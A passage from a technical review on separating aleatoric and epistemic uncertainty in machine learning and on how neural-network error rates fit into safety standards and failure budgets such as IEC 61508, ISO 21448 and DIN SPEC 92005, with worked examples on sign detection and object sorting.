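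Young proves that more data from ordinary conditions cannot lower the mutual information at the query if those data are equally likely under every value of J. In a simulation with smooth random curves that differ only outside the training range, the mutual information rose from 0.0115 nats with 2 data points to 0.0145 with 32. The increase was tiny but statistically clear in repeated runs.

This result matters to a team that plans to release its network once the mutual information has fallen far enough. Young turns it into a statistical test, in which a significant fall in the mutual information shows that ordinary data contain information about J. In simulations, the test detected such information in all ten runs where it was present and gave no false positives in ten runs without it. A flat curve proves little, because the decline may just be slow. The test also requires the exact mutual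 information, and calculating that requires knowing the candidate models, as one does in a simulation.

### "Reducible in principle"

Many researchers would reply that they never meant that only more of the same data could reduce epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's survey describes it as uncertainty that additional information could reduce in principle, and an observation at X = 1 is additional information. Haußmann and colleagues say that improved modelling and better theory can also reduce it. On this reading, Young's example is an ordinary case of epistemic uncertainty.

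The reply works, but an engineer can then no longer infer from the word "epistemic" that a larger training set will help. The reply also needs a limit on what counts as information, because if data from a thermal camera counts, even aleatoric uncertainty is reducible in principle. Defenders of the definition have to keep the inputs fixed and allow only information about how those inputs relate to the output. Doing so specifies a class of permitted data, which is what Young asks for.

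The literature also moves between the two readings. A doctoral thesis, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), says that additional information can in principle reduce epistemic uncertainty, and elsewhere that collecting more data or information reduces it. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, says epistemic uncertainty should shrink with more training data. Young answers the reply by arguing that researchers use the narrow reading in practice, whatever they say when asked. Some systems automatically request more samples of the usual kind wherever epistemic uncertainty is high, and papers validate new estimators by showing that their estimates fall as the data set grows.

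Young doesn't claim to be the first to notice that where uncertainty comes from and whether it can be reduced are separate questions. The formal contradiction is a fairly small step beyond that, and it affects only the literal definition. The rare-condition bound is more useful to a safety engineer because it holds however one defines the terms.

### What the mutual information measures

Other researchers object to the entropy measures themselves. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare two states of belief about a coin. In one, the learner knows nothing and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. In the other, the learner knows that the coin always lands on the same side, but not which side. The mutual information is 0.28 bits for the first learner and 1 bit, the maximum, for the second, who knows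 much more. They conclude that mutual information measures conflict between the candidate models rather than ignorance.

The aleatoric term has the opposite problem. For the ignorant learner it is 0.72 bits, although the coin's true entropy could be anything from 0 to 1 bit. The estimate of data noise therefore includes some of the learner's ignorance. Wimmer and colleagues also doubt that the two parts should add up to the total. If a learner's total and epistemic uncertainty both start at the maximum of the same scale, subtraction makes the aleatoric part zero, even for a noisy process.

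They found signs of this in practice. They trained image classifiers on growing shares of two standard data sets. The estimated aleatoric uncertainty should have approached a constant value from below, but in three of four cases it started high and fell. For shapes the classifiers had never seen, both uncertainty estimates rose with an ensemble, while almost only the epistemic estimate rose with a method that samples variations around a single trained network. An engineer following these estimates might order a better sensor when the problem needs more images, or get a different recommendation after switching methods.

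Part of the trouble is that researchers want more from the two words than two words can provide. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025) make this case in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. They find that "aleatoric" has stood for at least four quantities:

- the entropy of the predictions after unlimited data
- the entropy of the process that generates the training data
- the entropy of the process that generates the evaluation data
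- the expected entropy given the model

"Epistemic" has been used to mean the reduction in entropy that unlimited data would bring, uncertainty about the model's parameters, and the mutual information. These can differ a lot. In Young's noiseless example, the training labels have an entropy of 1 bit, but the labels at X = 1 have zero entropy once J is fixed.

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose to start from the decision at hand and measure uncertainty according to how serious errors would be. The reducible part of this uncertainty depends on the learning method and the policy for collecting data, so they tied it to the source of the data a year before Young did. This dependence can disappear for an ideal Bayesian learner whose candidate models include the right one and whose data cover all inputs densely, but they call these requirements very strict.

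They treat the mutual information as an estimate of how far unlimited data would reduce the uncertainty. This also explains the 0.28 bits. If the coin always lands heads, unlimited tosses reduce the entropy of the next toss by 1 bit, and if it is fair, they don't reduce it. The average reduction over all biases is 0.28 bits, which is correct for someone who considers every bias equally likely but can be far off for the particular coin being tossed.

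An inaccurate estimate can still help to choose data. In their experiments, using mutual information to choose which examples to label produced better models than using total entropy, even though total entropy usually estimated the long-run reduction in uncertainty more accurately.

### Ensemble disagreement depends on training

Young has two results on when ensemble disagreement fails as a substitute for the mutual information.

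One result concerns networks that train on many tasks, each with its own hidden bit J. The training data within a task contain no information about J, so the best prediction at X = 1 is 50/50. If training works well, every network in the ensemble learns to give this answer, and their disagreement goes to zero while the true mutual information does not change. Young simulated this with ensembles of eight small networks and label noise of 0.1. The estimated epistemic uncertainty fell from 0.231 nats after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000, although the true value was 0.368 throughout.

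These networks all predict 50/50, and the entropy formula counts all of that uncertainty as data noise. A few observations at X = 1 would remove more than half of it, but an engineer relying on the formula would think a better sensor was needed. In an ensemble whose members represented the possible values of J, some members would have predicted 10 percent and the others 90 percent, and their disagreement would have given the right value for the epistemic uncertainty.

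The other result concerns a single fixed data set, which is closer to how developers usually train an ensemble. Young proves it for linear models with more weights than data points and no label noise. The data then determine only some combinations of the weights, and training leaves the others at their random starting values. If these starting values have standard deviation α, and the true weights could plausibly vary with standard deviation τ, then

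$$\frac{\text{variance across the ensemble}}{\text{correct epistemic variance}} = \left(\frac{\alpha}{\tau}\right)^2 .$$

The developer chooses α as a training setting. A value ten times too small makes the ensemble's estimate of the epistemic variance 100 times too small. Simulations with 60 weights and 20 data points matched the predicted ensemble variance with a median error of 1.9 percent.

In the linear case the ratio is the same for every input, so the ensemble still ranks inputs correctly from least to most uncertain. A monitor that only has to find the most uncertain one percent of images could therefore work well, as long as its users don't treat its output as a correct value in nats. Young also cites earlier work showing that ensembles can represent the correct uncertainty if their starting values come from the right distribution and the training procedure preserves it.

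It is unclear how far either result applies to a pedestrian detector. Young expects practical ensembles to fall between the two cases but proves nothing about ensembles that do. The simulations used networks with only 32 hidden units and no real images. The results do show that disagreement has no guaranteed relation to the epistemic term, so a developer who relies on disagreement in a safety case needs separate evidence that it works for their network.

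### Training a network to report its own ignorance

Developers can avoid the extra computation of an ensemble by training one network to output its epistemic uncertainty directly. For the coin, such a network would output a distribution over possible biases, which would be wider when its epistemic uncertainty is higher. It is difficult to find a loss function (the penalty that training minimises) that makes this width appropriate.

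For ordinary probabilities, there have long been loss functions that a network minimises by predicting the true probability. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) proves that the loss functions proposed for the second level lack this property. If the loss is an average over the distribution of biases, the network always does best by putting all the probability on a single bias, so it will appear completely certain after ten tosses.

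To prevent this, developers add a penalty for narrow distributions, with a weight λ. Bengs and colleagues simulated a fair coin and measured the width of the best distribution on a scale from 0, for complete certainty about the bias, to about 10, for complete ignorance:

| Weight λ | After 10 tosses | After 100,000 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 3.2 |
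| 10 | 10.0 | 4.9 |

With moderate weights, the reported uncertainty falls as the data grow. But its size depends heavily on λ, which the developer picks, even though 100,000 tosses are enough to determine the bias almost exactly. The theorems cover weights that are too small or too large, and Bengs and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a range in between that neither covers.

In a follow-up, *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) extend the negative result to much broader classes of loss functions, though again not to all loss functions. They suspect the cause is that the network's output describes probabilities, but training compares it with single outcomes. They conclude that learning to represent uncertainty about probabilities requires a prior, an assumption about which probabilities are plausible before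 any data arrive, and the reported uncertainty will depend on that prior.

Collecting more than one label per example can partly separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) considers a model that gives many X-rays a 50 percent chance of needing a cast. Either every scan is ambiguous, or half clearly need a cast and half clearly don't, and the model cannot tell which. These cases look identical with one label per scan but are easy to distinguish with two independent labels, because the labels disagree on half of the ambiguous scans and never on the clear ones.

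Ahdritz and colleagues prove that a model calibrated against such repeated labels estimates aleatoric uncertainty correctly on average over all inputs that receive the same prediction, though its estimate for any single scan may be wrong. Repeated labels cannot be collected for outcomes that happen only once, such as whether a particular patient recovers. As with any calibration, the guarantee applies only to the kind of data that supplied the labels, so repeated labels from X = 0 would not help at X = 1.

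### From uncertainty to failures

These theorems concern what a learner knows and how to measure it, not failures, so they neither support nor refute a translation of the two kinds of uncertainty into the categories of IEC 61508. If a fixed network misreads the foreign lamp, that is still a systematic failure, whatever kind of uncertainty is involved. Young's three parts distinguish remedies for uncertainty more finely than the usual two, but they don't classify types of failure.

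The amount of uncertainty about one input is also a poor guide to the failure probability per demand, which is the chance of a wrong output on an input drawn at random from the conditions of use. A network that can only guess when the lamp appears will be wrong on half of the inputs that contain it. If the lamp appears in one input in ten million, these errors add 5 × 10⁻⁸ to the failure probability per demand. Across the border, where the lamp might appear in one input in a hundred, they would add 5 × 10⁻³, though the network's epistemic uncertainty about each such input would still be 0.37 nats.

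## Safety calculations that treat model errors as random

Engineers show that a safety function meets its SIL by combining the failure probabilities of its hardware parts and comparing the total with the limit. Since 2020, several researchers have proposed adding neural networks to this calculation, as if a network were a relay with a known chance of sticking. They argue that a network will certainly make some errors, so a total that leaves them out understates the risk.

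The errors are still systematic under IEC 61508, and are random only in the weaker sense that inputs arrive unpredictably. Each proposal also needs an assumption about the inputs to turn measured errors into a number for the budget. If that assumption fails, the number can be wrong by a factor of several hundred.

### Class overlap and estimation risk

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, Braband and Schäbe (2020) argue that a learned component can be predictable only statistically. They therefore assign part of the budget for random hardware failures to the algorithm, and an assessor then checks the mathematical model behind it.

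Their example is a device that sorts objects into "left" and "right" according to a single measured value. The values of each kind follow a normal distribution, with means m_L and m_R and spreads σ_L and σ_R. The device answers "left" up to a threshold z and "right" above it. If calling a left object "right" is the dangerous error, its probability is

$$\alpha = 1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{z - m_L}{\sigma_L}\right),$$

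where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the means are 0 and 4, both spreads are 1 and the threshold is 2. Then α is about 0.023, because that share of left objects has values above 2. This error comes from the overlap between the two classes. It is aleatoric, since more training data would not move the objects apart.

In practice, a developer has to estimate the means and spreads from samples. Braband and Schäbe replace the estimates with confidence bounds chosen to make the calculated error large. Each bound has a probability γ of being too optimistic. The formula for α uses two bounds, one for the mean and one for the spread, so Braband and Schäbe add 2γ to cover the epistemic risk that either bound is too optimistic.

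For SIL 1, the device may fail on at most one demand in ten. Braband and Schäbe give half of this limit to the hardware and half to the algorithm, and then divide the algorithm's share again:

$$0.05 = \alpha + 2\gamma = 0.025 + 2 \times 0.0125 .$$

The paper stops at this split, but it is easy to try out. Suppose a developer measures 50 left objects and happens to get exactly the right estimates, a mean of 0 and a spread of 1. With γ at 0.0125, the unfavourable bounds are 0.33 for the mean and 1.29 for the spread, and α rises to about 0.10. The device then exceeds not only the algorithm's share but the whole SIL 1 limit:

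| Case | α | α + 2γ |
|---|---|---|
| Means 4 apart, parameters known | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Means 4 apart, 50 samples | 0.097 | 0.122 |
| Means 4 apart, about 18,000 samples | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| Means 5.7 apart, 50 samples | 0.025 | 0.050 |

These figures use an upper bound for the left mean, as the paper's text requires. The paper's printed formula subtracts the margin instead of adding it, which would give an α of only 0.035 for 50 samples and make the device look safer than the data justify.

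The budget contains both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but α and 2γ do not separate them cleanly. Of the 0.122 in the table, only 0.023 comes from class overlap. The rest comes from the small sample, mostly because the cautious bounds inflate α.

The two terms also describe different patterns of failure. An α of 0.023 means that any device, on any day, fails on about one left object in 44. But if the true spread lies above its bound, every device built from that sample is worse than promised throughout its service. The sum α + 2γ is a valid upper limit on the chance of failure at one demand, but only for someone who doesn't know the true parameters. Braband and Schäbe accept that this reading of γ is Bayesian and depends on a suitable prior.

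### The shape of the distribution

The calculation depends most on the assumption that the values follow a normal distribution. Suppose that one percent of left objects belong to an unlisted variety with values around 4. The device gets nearly all of these wrong, and the true α rises from 0.023 to 0.032. A sample of 50 has a 60 percent chance of containing none of them, in which case no confidence bound would reveal the problem. The increase is tolerable at SIL 1. At SIL 4, where the limit is 0.0001, this variety alone would produce an error rate about a hundred times the limit.

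Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because it assumes that the developer knows the true model. They illustrate the risk of a wrong model with four data sets that the statistician Francis Anscombe published in 1973. The sets agree in all the usual summary statistics to at least two decimal places, but they look very different when plotted, and a straight line is a sensible fit for only one of them.

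Operating experience could in principle replace analysis of the model. For software already in use, Braband and Schäbe ask for 3 million failure-free hours at SIL 1 and 300 million at SIL 4, totals they say are hard to accumulate in practice. Ten thousand devices running continuously would need more than three years to reach the SIL 4 figure.

They see two ways to avoid the difficulty. Developers can use AI only where its errors have no critical consequences, or they can add a simpler conventional system that checks every dangerous decision and blocks it if necessary. For all other uses, they challenge other researchers to consider a set of points in a plane, divided into two classes by an unknown process. The researchers must state the assumptions under which a safety argument could meet a recognised standard, and explain how an engineer could check those assumptions in practice. They conclude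 that if nobody can do this in two dimensions, at least some kinds of AI algorithm are unusable for safety functions.

### Twelve images of a sign

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) starts from a system's safety target and works down to its neural network. He writes that aircraft engineers have so far passed numerical safety targets down only to hardware. His example, adapted from a 2024 case study by Dmitriev and colleagues, is a system that warns pilots when they are taxiing towards a "No Entry" sign. A neural network checks each camera image for the sign, and the system counts the detections using a fixed rule.

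Pilots are supposed to watch for these signs themselves, so the case study classifies a missing warning as a minor failure, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree, which traces an unwanted event back to failures of individual components, allots 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the learned component misses. An average flight passes two such signs, so the target is half that figure, or 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign.

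At 30 knots, a pilot who reacts after 3 seconds and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 66 metres to stop. Detection starts at most 85 metres from the sign, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to confirm it. The network receives 12 images in that time, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six.

Pai treats the 12 results as independent, each with the same probability p of a miss. The system fails to confirm the sign if it misses seven or more, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of that:

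$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{\,i}\,(1-p)^{12-i} .$$

This equals 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. To leave a margin, Pai requires a miss rate of at most 0.1, which makes the failure probability about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A network that misses the sign in one in ten images would therefore be good enough for a function that may fail in only two of ten thousand cases.

The result is sensitive to the formula. Dmitriev and colleagues used a Poisson distribution, required only five detections and accepted a miss rate of up to 0.19. With the same number of detections and miss rate, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the target.

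Pai also calculates how many images a developer needs to check the miss rate. If the measured rate may differ from the true one by at most ε, except with probability δ, the number of independent samples η must satisfy

$$\eta \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2}{\delta} .$$

He sets ε to 0.012, half the distance between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 0.001, and calculates that 26,393 samples are needed. At 12 frames per approach, about 2,200 approaches would yield this many frames, but they are not enough because successive frames are not independent.

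### Is it legitimate to call the misses random?

Pai states that the network does not behave randomly, because it always gives the same answer to the same image. He assigns it a probability of failure per demand, which is well defined even for deterministic software.

He also admits that the 12 images are not independent, because they show the same scene a moment apart. He defends the binomial model on the grounds that he uses it only to set requirements, not to verify them. A developer must later test the component on realistic image sequences. He adds that random behaviour lies between the best case, in which the network is always right, and the worst, in which it is consistently wrong. He therefore concludes that requirements based on random behaviour meet the target by construction and represent the worst that is tolerable.

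The conclusion does not follow. Detectors can have the same miss rate per image and very different failure probabilities per sign, depending on how the misses cluster. In each row below, the network misses the sign in 10 percent of all images:

| How the misses occur | Probability of failing to confirm a sign | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in each image | 0.00005 | One quarter |
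| 1% of signs missed in every image, the others in 9.1% of images at random | 0.01 | 50 times |
| 10% of signs missed in every image, the others never | 0.1 | 500 times |

A few faded signs are enough to invalidate the calculation. If the network misses ordinary signs in 10 percent of images at random, the system meets its target only if the network persistently misses fewer than about one sign in 6,700. A test that counts single images would not reveal such a small group of signs, because they hardly change the overall miss rate.

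Pai's insistence on realistic testing addresses this, since his requirements include the overall limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ as well as the miss rate per image. But the developer then has to demonstrate the overall limit directly, which takes about 15,000 separate approaches without a missed sign for 95 percent confidence. The binomial calculation is still useful as a first design target for the network, but it cannot replace those tests.

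### How misses cluster in practice

Successive video frames are very similar. *Pack and Detect* (2018), a paper on speeding up object detection, reports that the areas objects occupy in consecutive frames overlap by 94.4 percent on average across 555 videos. A detector can still give different results on similar frames, because a small change in the pixels may be enough to make it miss an object. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) is about misses of this kind, in which the detector fails in one frame but succeeds in the frames just before and after it. A rule that needs only six detections out of 12 handles such misses well.

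Motro and Ghosh (2019) argue in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* that misses often last longer because they depend on stable features of the object and its surroundings. In one recording, a detector using lidar, a laser range sensor, lost a distant car for three time steps. They attribute this to the distance and to black surfaces absorbing the laser light.

They calculate the probability that a tracker, the software that follows objects from one time step to the next, should assign to the car's presence in such a case. Suppose this probability starts at 99.9 percent. If the tracker treats each miss as an independent event with a probability of 5 percent, three misses in a row reduce the probability that the car is there to 11 percent. If the tracker allows for objects that stay undetectable for a while, that probability is still 87.5 percent after the three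 misses. The independence assumption would bring the tracker close to dropping a car that is still on the road ahead.

Tests on real driving data showed a smaller effect. Allowing for persistent misses raised a standard tracking score from 73.4 to 74.7 with a simple detector, and from 86.4 to 86.6 with a strong one. Motro and Ghosh suggest that the strong detector may have had few unexpected misses. The score also averages over whole recordings, so it is a poor measure of the rare long runs of misses that matter in a safety calculation.

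An engineer can avoid assuming independence by assuming instead that every miss causes a crash. Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, do this for a car that drives at 40 kilometres per hour and encounters a stopped vehicle every 500 metres. They multiply the miss rate, 0.23 per frame, by the chance of such an encounter, 0.0022 per frame. The result is 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per frame, which would be about 18 crashes an hour at ten frames per second.

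In this scenario, a crash takes 14 misses in a row. The tracker drops the stopped vehicle after nine, and five more make the collision unavoidable. If misses were independent, the probability of such a run would be 0.23¹⁴, or about 10⁻⁹, and the car would crash once in ten million hours. A detector with this miss rate could therefore have a very high or a very low crash rate, and narrowing that range would require data on how long its misses last.

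### Bounds from learning theory

Pai's sample-size formula works for test images that had no influence on the network. Errors on the training images are a biased guide, because training selects weights that fit those images. Learning theory corrects for this with a generalisation bound, which Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, propose to use in safety calculations. With probability at least 1 − δ,

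$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + f(H, D, \delta),$$

where H is the family of candidate models and D the training set. The correction f usually grows with the flexibility of the family. Engineers would put the bound into the hazard analysis like a hardware failure probability. If the resulting hazard rate was too high, they would collect more data and train again.

Kaindl and Kramer call this a vision and acknowledge its problems. The bounds available for deep networks at the time differed from the measured errors by orders of magnitude. They could help rank networks, but they could not show that a network meets a limit of 10⁻⁴. The theory also requires the data in training and in use to follow the same distribution. Adding difficult cases to the training set, which Kaindl and Kramer recommend, can violate this requirement. They suggest separate models or distributions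 for different contexts, such as a Californian highway and an old Italian city, much as engineers use different failure rates for hardware at different temperatures.

Even a perfect bound would give only the total error. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, divide this total into parts and link each part to one kind of uncertainty. They start from the generalisation error G(N) of a network N, which they equate with the probability of failure on demand in IEC 61508. Then

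$$G(N) = \underbrace{G(N) - G_{\text{family}}}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{G_{\text{family}} - G^*}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{G^*}_{\text{Bayes error}} ,$$

where G_family is the lowest error that any network of the same architecture could reach, and G* is the lowest error that any classifier could reach. Bensalem and colleagues attribute the Bayes error to aleatoric uncertainty and the other two to epistemic uncertainty. Better training reduces the estimation error, and a better architecture reduces the approximation error. The Bayes error is irreducible during training, but they write that developers can still reduce it when they collect and prepare the data.

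This is the closest any of these proposals comes to a failure budget with an aleatoric and an epistemic entry. The left-right device shows, though, that the entries are not separate groups of failures. Suppose that left and right objects are equally common. With the best threshold, 2, the device gets 2.3 percent of objects wrong, which is the Bayes error. The approximation error is zero because no other kind of rule does better. A developer with a small sample might choose a threshold of 2.3 instead, which raises the total error to 2.8 percent. The estimation error is the difference, about 0.5 percentage points.

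But more than 0.5 percent of the answers have changed. For 1.1 percent of objects, the new threshold is wrong where the best one would have been right, and for 0.6 percent it is right where the best one would have been wrong. The epistemic entry is the difference between these two figures. An engineer can use it to judge how far better training could lower the failure rate, but cannot use it to count the epistemic failures in a log.

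Bensalem and colleagues also list possible shifts in the data after deployment under aleatoric uncertainty. This seems inconsistent with their own scheme, which treats reducible errors as epistemic, because training on data from the new conditions would often reduce the errors these shifts cause.

### A rate for stated conditions

None of these calculations uses the correspondence between aleatoric uncertainty and random failure. If that correspondence held, the budget for random failures would include only errors from data noise, and engineers would address epistemic uncertainty through better development methods. Braband and Schäbe include the estimation risk in the budget, and Pai uses the total miss rate without separating the misses by cause. Both approaches are right, because a missed sign is just as dangerous whether the image was blurred or the training set was too small.

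The failure rate is also uncertain. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), which likewise models perception failures with probabilities and rates, calls for engineers to quantify the epistemic uncertainty of these estimates, because reliable components fail too rarely for engineers to estimate their failure rates accurately. Uncertainty about the failure rate can be very different from uncertainty about what a particular image shows. Suppose a network misses every wheelchair user, and one pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair. After enough tests, an engineer would know the resulting miss rate of 0.001 quite precisely, although every one of these misses comes from something the network never learned.

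The conditions that determine an error rate can also change over time. Pai notes that his miss rate stays constant only as long as the distribution of inputs does, so a safety case has to state how long the engineers expect that distribution to remain stable.

Even under stable conditions, the rate is an average over everyone who uses the system. Suppose one sign approach in 10,000 is at an airport with an unusual sign design that the network never recognises. These approaches add 1 × 10⁻⁴ to the failure probability. If misses elsewhere are independent and contribute 5 × 10⁻⁵, the total is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ and the system meets its target, even though pilots at that airport never get a warning. A loose camera cable could produce the same average, so engineers cannot tell from the average alone whether to repair the cable or retrain the network.

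## What standards and safety arguments do with uncertainty

Two international standards for road vehicles divide safety problems by whether the system contains a fault. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard, covers faults such as a loose camera cable. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers problems that occur without a fault, such as a sign that the network never learned.

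### Hazards without a fault

ISO 26262 has the same two classes of failure as IEC 61508 and, as Delseny and colleagues observed, considers only systematic failures for software. That class does not fit a learned component well, because there may be no mistake to find. Even if the training code ran as intended on data that met their specification, the network will still misread some signs.

ISO 21448 covers such errors. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) describes the hazard as coming from a latent insufficiency in the function, which has no effect until a triggering condition in the surroundings exposes it. The hazard can arise without a software bug or broken part. This resembles Schäbe's controller that fails on the first cold night, except that the controller violated its specification and the network may not have.

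The standard distinguishes two types of insufficiency. A specification insufficiency is a gap in the description of safe behaviour, such as not stating that people on mobility scooters count as pedestrians. A performance insufficiency is a technical shortcoming, such as a network that reacts differently to two nearly identical images. Neither type corresponds to a single kind of uncertainty. In the example of the 400 wrong frames, the failures from glare would presumably be a performance insufficiency and involve aleatoric uncertainty. The failures on the unknown sign variant would be a performance insufficiency if the specification listed the variant and a specification insufficiency if it didn't, but the uncertainty would not be aleatoric in either case.

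Under ISO 21448, developers also set acceptance criteria, which can be numerical, such as an acceptable accident rate. They then try to find as many triggering conditions as possible and make them safe, so that few unknown ones remain. Developers can therefore give a learned function a numerical target, which IEC 61508 doesn't set for software, without classifying the function's errors as random.

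According to Burton and Herd, ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 document on AI in road vehicles, builds on this approach, though they wrote while it was still in development. Fraunhofer IKS's *Uncertainty Estimation for (High-Risk) AI Systems*, a page advertising the institute's consulting services, says that ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 both require a systematic approach to uncertainty. An approach could be systematic without separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, for example by listing sources of uncertainty with a measure against each.

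Outside the car industry, the main document is ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence - Functional safety and AI systems* (2025), it is meant to make developers aware of the properties and risk factors of AI and the available safety methods. The table of contents of ISO/IEC TR 5469, which Standards Australia publishes, lists vulnerability to "hardware random failures" under testing, and statistical evaluation and ensembles among the architectural measures. These headings suggest that the document keeps the old meaning of "random failure" and treats a network's error rate as a matter of system design.

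The successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, will contain requirements but is not finished. The comment period on the committee draft of its third part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026. DIN still lists the first part as a project and describes it as a companion to the applicable functional safety standards, so developers would still need IEC 61508 or its equivalent. BSI, the British standards body, says the series keeps the scope of the original and includes specific details on machine learning.

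### "Uncertainty-related faults"

The German series VDE-AR-E 2842-61, *Development and Trustworthiness of autonomous / cognitive Systems*, may go further and add a class of its own. The series comes from the electrical engineering association VDE and covers systems that often contain AI but need not. Its development process is based on the one in IEC 61508. The parts on the system level and the technology level came out in new editions in July 2025, while the part on management is still the 2021 edition.

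The evidence for the extra class is *Neuer Standard* (2021), a medizin&technik interview with Henrik Putzer, who chaired the working group. He describes failure rates, human error, systematic faults, random faults and ageing parts as familiar, but says AI can bring a new kind of fault, "uncertainty-related faults". In neural networks, these arise from uncertainty about how the network compresses its data, which features it extracts and how it combines them into a result.

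Putzer describes the developers' ignorance of the network, whereas epistemic uncertainty in machine learning is ignorance of how inputs relate to outputs. One can occur without the other. Braband and Schäbe's device for sorting objects into "left" and "right" uses a single threshold that anyone can understand, but it still gets 2.3 percent of objects wrong because the classes overlap. A network that nobody understands might sort them all correctly if it had better inputs. It is unclear whether the sorting device's errors would belong to Putzer's new class.

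In the earlier white paper behind the series, *Trustworthy Autonomous/Cognitive Systems* (2020), Putzer and Wozniak call AI a third kind of technology beside hardware and software, but they do not propose a third class of failure. They treat AI separately because a programmer can trace each unit of code to a requirement, while the requirements for a neural network are only implicit in its training data. They mention the two uncertainties once, advising special care when analysts combine them. In their approach, a finished AI element comes with an "uncertainty confidence indicator", a value that reflects the methods, metrics and measures behind it. They leave its definition to later work, so an engineer could not yet enter it in a failure budget.

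Rasmus Adler, a safety researcher at Fraunhofer IESE, left a similar question open when he presented the series. A diagram in *Das Spaltmaß für KI-Systeme* (Adler, 2022) labels "SIL" with an exclamation mark at the system level and a question mark at the level of the AI element. He shows an estimator that gives the probability of a wrong output and attributes it to three sources: the limits of the learned model, poor input quality in use (for example, from rain), and differences between the expected and the actual context. Rain mostly causes noise in the data, but the limits of a learned model can include both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

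VDE's summaries of the 2025 parts do not mention classes of failure. The Johner Institute, which advises medical device makers, says in an article to which Adler and Putzer contributed that the series adds uncertainty to existing rules, but the article does not describe a third class. The institute also thinks auditors are unlikely to demand the series as the state of the art. Putzer's statement matters because he chaired the group, but a remark in an interview is weak evidence of what the rule requires. If the class exists, it is evidence against the proposed correspondence, because a group that saw data noise as random failure and model ignorance as systematic failure would not have needed a third class.

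### Requirements for the estimates themselves

DIN SPEC 92005, *Artificial Intelligence - Uncertainty quantification in machine learning* (2024), is about the quality of uncertainty estimates. It groups its requirements and recommendations under twelve headings, including calibration, overconfidence, statistical confidence, sources, situation awareness and system integration. Two of the other headings cover whether people can understand the results and the method that produced them.

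Statistical confidence matters because developers calibrate an estimator on limited data. Suppose a network got 5 of 500 rainy test images wrong. An estimator could then report an error probability of 1 percent for rain. But with so few errors, the true figure could easily be higher, and an engineer can be 95 percent confident only that it is below about 2.1 percent. A vehicle that adjusts its speed to the estimate should use the higher number. Both numbers are valid only if rain in service is like rain in the test.

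The main text of DIN SPEC 92005 has a clause on sources of uncertainty in machine learning models. Fraunhofer IESE's publication *DIN SPEC 92005* recommends classifying uncertainty by these sources as practical, but the institute is not neutral, since it provided the working group's deputy chairman. The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is in a separate informative annex, which gives background but sets no requirements. This placement seems sensible, since a vehicle's braking decision requires only the total probability that its camera is wrong.

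### From a test result to a safety case

Burton and Herd analyse what can go wrong when a safety case uses an error rate measured on a test sample to support a claim about performance on the road. Their paper is theoretical and uses a pedestrian detector as its example.

They first sort uncertainty by where it arises. The environment is uncertain because traffic is complex and unpredictable. Observations are uncertain because sensors have noise, limited resolution and a limited field of view. The technical system adds uncertainty through the models and algorithms that interpret the observations. Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can occur in the same place. In the observations, for example, a camera's noise is aleatoric and a gap in the collected data is epistemic.

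Assurance uncertainty is a lack of confidence in the safety argument itself, because the argument may be incomplete or invalid. To see how it arises, let fail(i) be 1 if the network violates its safety requirement on input i, and 0 otherwise. Burton and Herd's comparison is then, in simplified notation, between

$$p_{\text{actual}} = \sum_i P(i)\,\mathrm{fail}(i) \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{\text{estimated}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathrm{fail}(j) ,$$

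where P(i) is the probability that input i occurs in the operating conditions and j runs over the n test samples. Nobody knows P(i) for an open road. The estimate gives every sample equal weight, which is only right if the developer drew the samples the way the road will. Developers also rarely measure fail(i) directly. The requirement may be to avoid collisions, while the test measures detection rates or robustness to noise, and somebody has to argue that these are good substitutes.

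How far an engineer can express such doubts in numbers depends on the doubt. Burton and Herd adopt four levels from the economist Sheila Dow. The examples in the table are for a pedestrian detector:

| Level | What is uncertain | Example | What an engineer can state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The outcome, because of chance in the world | Whether a blurred shape is a person | A probability or a variance |
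| 2 | The probability itself | The miss rate after a finite test | A confidence interval |
| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete | Whether the test covered enough kinds of pedestrian | A subjective probability at best |
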